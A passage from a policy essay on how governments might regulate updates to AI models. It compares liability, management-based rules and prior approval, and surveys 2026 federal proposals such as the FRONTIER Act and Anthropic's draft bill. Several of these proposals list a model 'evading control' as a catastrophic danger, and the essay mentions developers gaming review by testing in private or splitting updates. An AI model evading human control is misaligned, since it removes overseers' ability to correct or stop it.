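The other two favour regulation. A company worth $2 billion that takes a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm creates an expected loss of $100 million, but expects to pay only $20 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Many victims would also never sue. Someone who took bad medical advice from a chatbot may not know that the developer changed the model the week before, let alone be able to prove that the change caused the advice.

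Liability is most useful for moderate harms that victims can trace, such as an unwanted purchase by an AI agent. It is weakest for catastrophes and for small harms spread over many people. Shavell concluded that lawsuits and regulation often work best together, which seems right here.

If a regulator intervenes, it need not approve individual products. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied rules that require a firm to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan. Food companies, for example, have to work out where contamination could enter their production. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries whose firms differ too much for one technical rule and whose results are hard for the government to measure.

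AI developers meet both conditions, and the state laws on safety frameworks already take this approach. But the approach also assumes that inspectors can tell a serious plan from a merely plausible document, which is hard when results are hard to measure. A nuclear inspector can at least look at a pump, whereas an AI inspector may find a well-written procedure for testing updates and be unable to tell whether the tests detect anything.

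*Research and the Approval Process* (2019), by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, uses a mathematical model to examine the case for requiring approval. In the model, a firm pays for one test after another, and the regulator sees the results. The firm stops when it has enough evidence to win approval, or when further tests no longer seem worth the money. If evidence is expensive enough, society can be better off letting the firm decide whether to release its product, because a demanding regulator might lead it to abandon a good one.

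Automated tests of an AI model cost far less than a clinical trial, so expense is a weak reason to leave decisions about safety-relevant updates to the developer. Expense is a stronger reason when the possible harm is very rare or would take a year to appear.

Models of this kind also assume that the regulator sees every test, as *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out, and this assumption is more of a problem. It is roughly true of drugs, because a company needs the FDA's permission to study a new drug in people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. But an AI developer could train five versions of an update, test them all in private and submit the one that passed. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer's software to log every safety test before it runs, including tests of versions the developer later abandons.

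### Approval designed for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell examine whether a system like the FDA's could work for the most capable AI models. They define *approval regulation* as compulsory testing plus a veto, with the regulator using the test results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They argue that this works in medicine because the regulator can identify the product and the companies involved, knows which dangers to look for, and can usually find out if someone develops or sells a drug without permission.

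Updates to AI models fit these conditions badly. A drug is a particular molecule, so reports from thousands of patients all concern the same product. A chatbot may have changed several times between two incident reports, so the reports may describe different products. It is also hard to say when fine-tuning, or a change to the surrounding software, creates a new product that needs its own approval.

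Companies that build on another developer's model also change the product. A bank building a customer-service assistant, for example, might write its own system prompt and choose its own filter. An approval requirement that covered only the original developer would miss these changes. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator may also need to approve some of these companies' decisions. But such companies often lack the expertise to test a model thoroughly and cannot see how the original developer trained it.

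Unapproved updates may be harder to detect than unapproved new models. Carpenter and Ezell note that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it might notice. Fine-tuning can take far less, and rewording a system prompt takes almost none. To detect these changes, a regulator would probably need access to the developer's release records.

They also doubt that regulators know enough about the possible harms. Doctors have studied drug-related liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability. An AI regulator may be unable to assign a probability to a known danger, and may not have thought of the worst one. The authors compare expert probing of AI models with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

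Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out prior approval, and better tests and clearer industry practices could make it more workable. For now, their analysis supports requiring approval for changes with definite boundaries, such as a new tool, a public release of weights or a change to a fixed safety limit. It gives much less support to requiring approval for every new version of the weights.

### Arguments about who should decide

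The case for internal sign-off is strongest when updates are frequent, reversible and mostly harmless. The people who made the change can test it and withdraw it within a day or so, while an outside reviewer would spend the first week learning what it does. However, the developer bears nearly all the losses from a delay but only part of the damage from a harmful release, so even honest managers will release some updates that they would hold back if they had to compensate everyone affected.

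Officials have the opposite bias. A legislative committee may demand an explanation if a regulator approves an update that kills someone, but when a useful update is delayed for two months, the people it would have helped probably never find out. The regulator will therefore tend to ask for more evidence than the risk justifies, and *C* will be higher than the regulator's own accounts show.

A government with a veto could also use it for political ends, even if it tests models well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the president can already keep a model off the market without a specific statute, a published threshold or an explanation. It cites the export controls of June 2026 and a later statement by Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, that the government would probably use them again on a company that did not "cooperate".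 Cato fears that a president could punish a developer because its chatbot seemed "too woke", and says the company could not ask a court to review the decision if the government published no reasons.

The last point may go too far, since a company can sue over a violation of its constitutional rights even if officials give no reasons. But the violation would be much harder to prove without stated reasons. Cato's main objection is sound, but it is to unlimited discretion, and a law could limit officials' discretion with written criteria, deadlines and appeals. Nuclear operators and drug companies have such protections. Without a law, a developer has no duty to seek approval and no protection from a sudden ban.

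The case for prior approval rests largely on how it changes what firms do before they apply. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a firm has a reason to run tests it would otherwise skip when the regulator's standard is higher than its own. A drug company also wants a good reputation with the officials who will judge its next product. An AI developer would have even more reason not to mislead its regulator, because it would submit another update within weeks.

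A regulator has less influence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years after promising 85 further studies, companies had completed only 26. A regulator that approves an AI update on condition that the developer studies its long-term effects should therefore make the approval expire if the developer does not deliver the results.

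A mixed system tries to give each decision to the side whose bias would do less damage. The developer decides on changes that it can easily reverse, and the regulator decides on those that could cause severe or permanent harm. In the worked example, this arrangement is preferable as long as the screeners flag at least one of the four defective updates. In practice, developers would try to avoid the regulator's review by splitting up their updates or describing them in favourable terms, as firms in other industries have done.

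Requiring approval for every update would remove the line between those that need it and those that don't, but in the example it would cost $90 million a year to prevent $15 million of additional harm. Making the line harder to exploit would be cheaper. The regulator could require approval whenever a change touches a fixed limit, check a random sample of the updates that developers classify as minor, and keep the power to review any update before its release. Small developers would still find this harder to follow than a single rule, and might need help classifying their updates.

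### The proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals were under discussion in late 2026, and none is known to require approval of updates before release. They would instead let the government stop a model that seemed likely to cause a catastrophe.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Like the state laws, it sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The danger must come from the model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

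The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limits on this power. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement, normally with notice and a chance to fix the problem, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would address much of Cato's complaint, although the government might still use export controls to restrict a model by citing a different reason.

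For updates, the bill requires a public report before or with the release of a "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples in the bill include releasing weights, adding a feature and allowing new kinds of fine-tuning. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more precise criteria. This improves on the state laws, which leave the interpretation to developers.

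Of the imaginary chatbot's three updates, the ability to buy things on the web might need a report, because it would be a new feature. It is less certain that the looser hacking filter would need one, because it adds nothing to the product. Retraining is also unclear, because the definition does not mention it, but another clause of the bill refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that the drafters meant to include it.

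The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI over the previous three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it, taking account of probability and size, much as in the calculation above. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that a material change to a model had invalidated its earlier conclusion. The department could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but none of these requirements would delay the update itself.

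An emergency order would also cover versions that anyone made by retraining the banned model, unless the order excluded them, so a developer could not avoid it with a minor update. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. It probably would not bind a stranger who had downloaded published weights a month before the order.

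Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. The imminence requirement is the bill's main weakness for updates, because a change that doubles a small risk of disaster may be well worth stopping even though the disaster is not imminent.

Anthropic has written a competing draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger before the model could be suspended. The danger would have to meet the same numerical threshold as in the House bill and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours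 to report such a danger to the department. The News International reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model.

Anthropic told reporters that its draft bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's order gives developers more protection from political pressure, but a dangerous model could stay in use during the court case. Anthropic has an interest in that protection because it would be subject to the law, and the government had recently forced it to withdraw two models.

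Much less is public about the Senate's version, which Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been drafting with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would override state AI laws.

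| | Anthropic's draft | House FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may block a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | The federal government, with a role for the courts |
| On what evidence | A foreseeable, imminent danger above the threshold | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgement is enough for 45 days | Not public |
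| Are updates covered? | Press accounts mention reports on new models, but not updates | Yes, through public reports, extra assessments and emergency orders | Not public |
| Status in early December 2026 | A proposal to lawmakers | In committee, with a revision under way | No public text |

An earlier Senate bill came closer to requiring prior approval. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would forbid anyone from deploying a highly capable system without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme. But compliance may not require passing the programme's tests, so a developer might be free to release a model that did badly on them.

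All these proposals have moved slowly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators might introduce their bill within a week, but there is no sign that they had done so by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on 23 July. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

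The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which changed the negotiations. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand instead of overriding them, as the original would have done. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

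Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is then likely to lead the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Democrats will still be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, and Donald Trump's administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.
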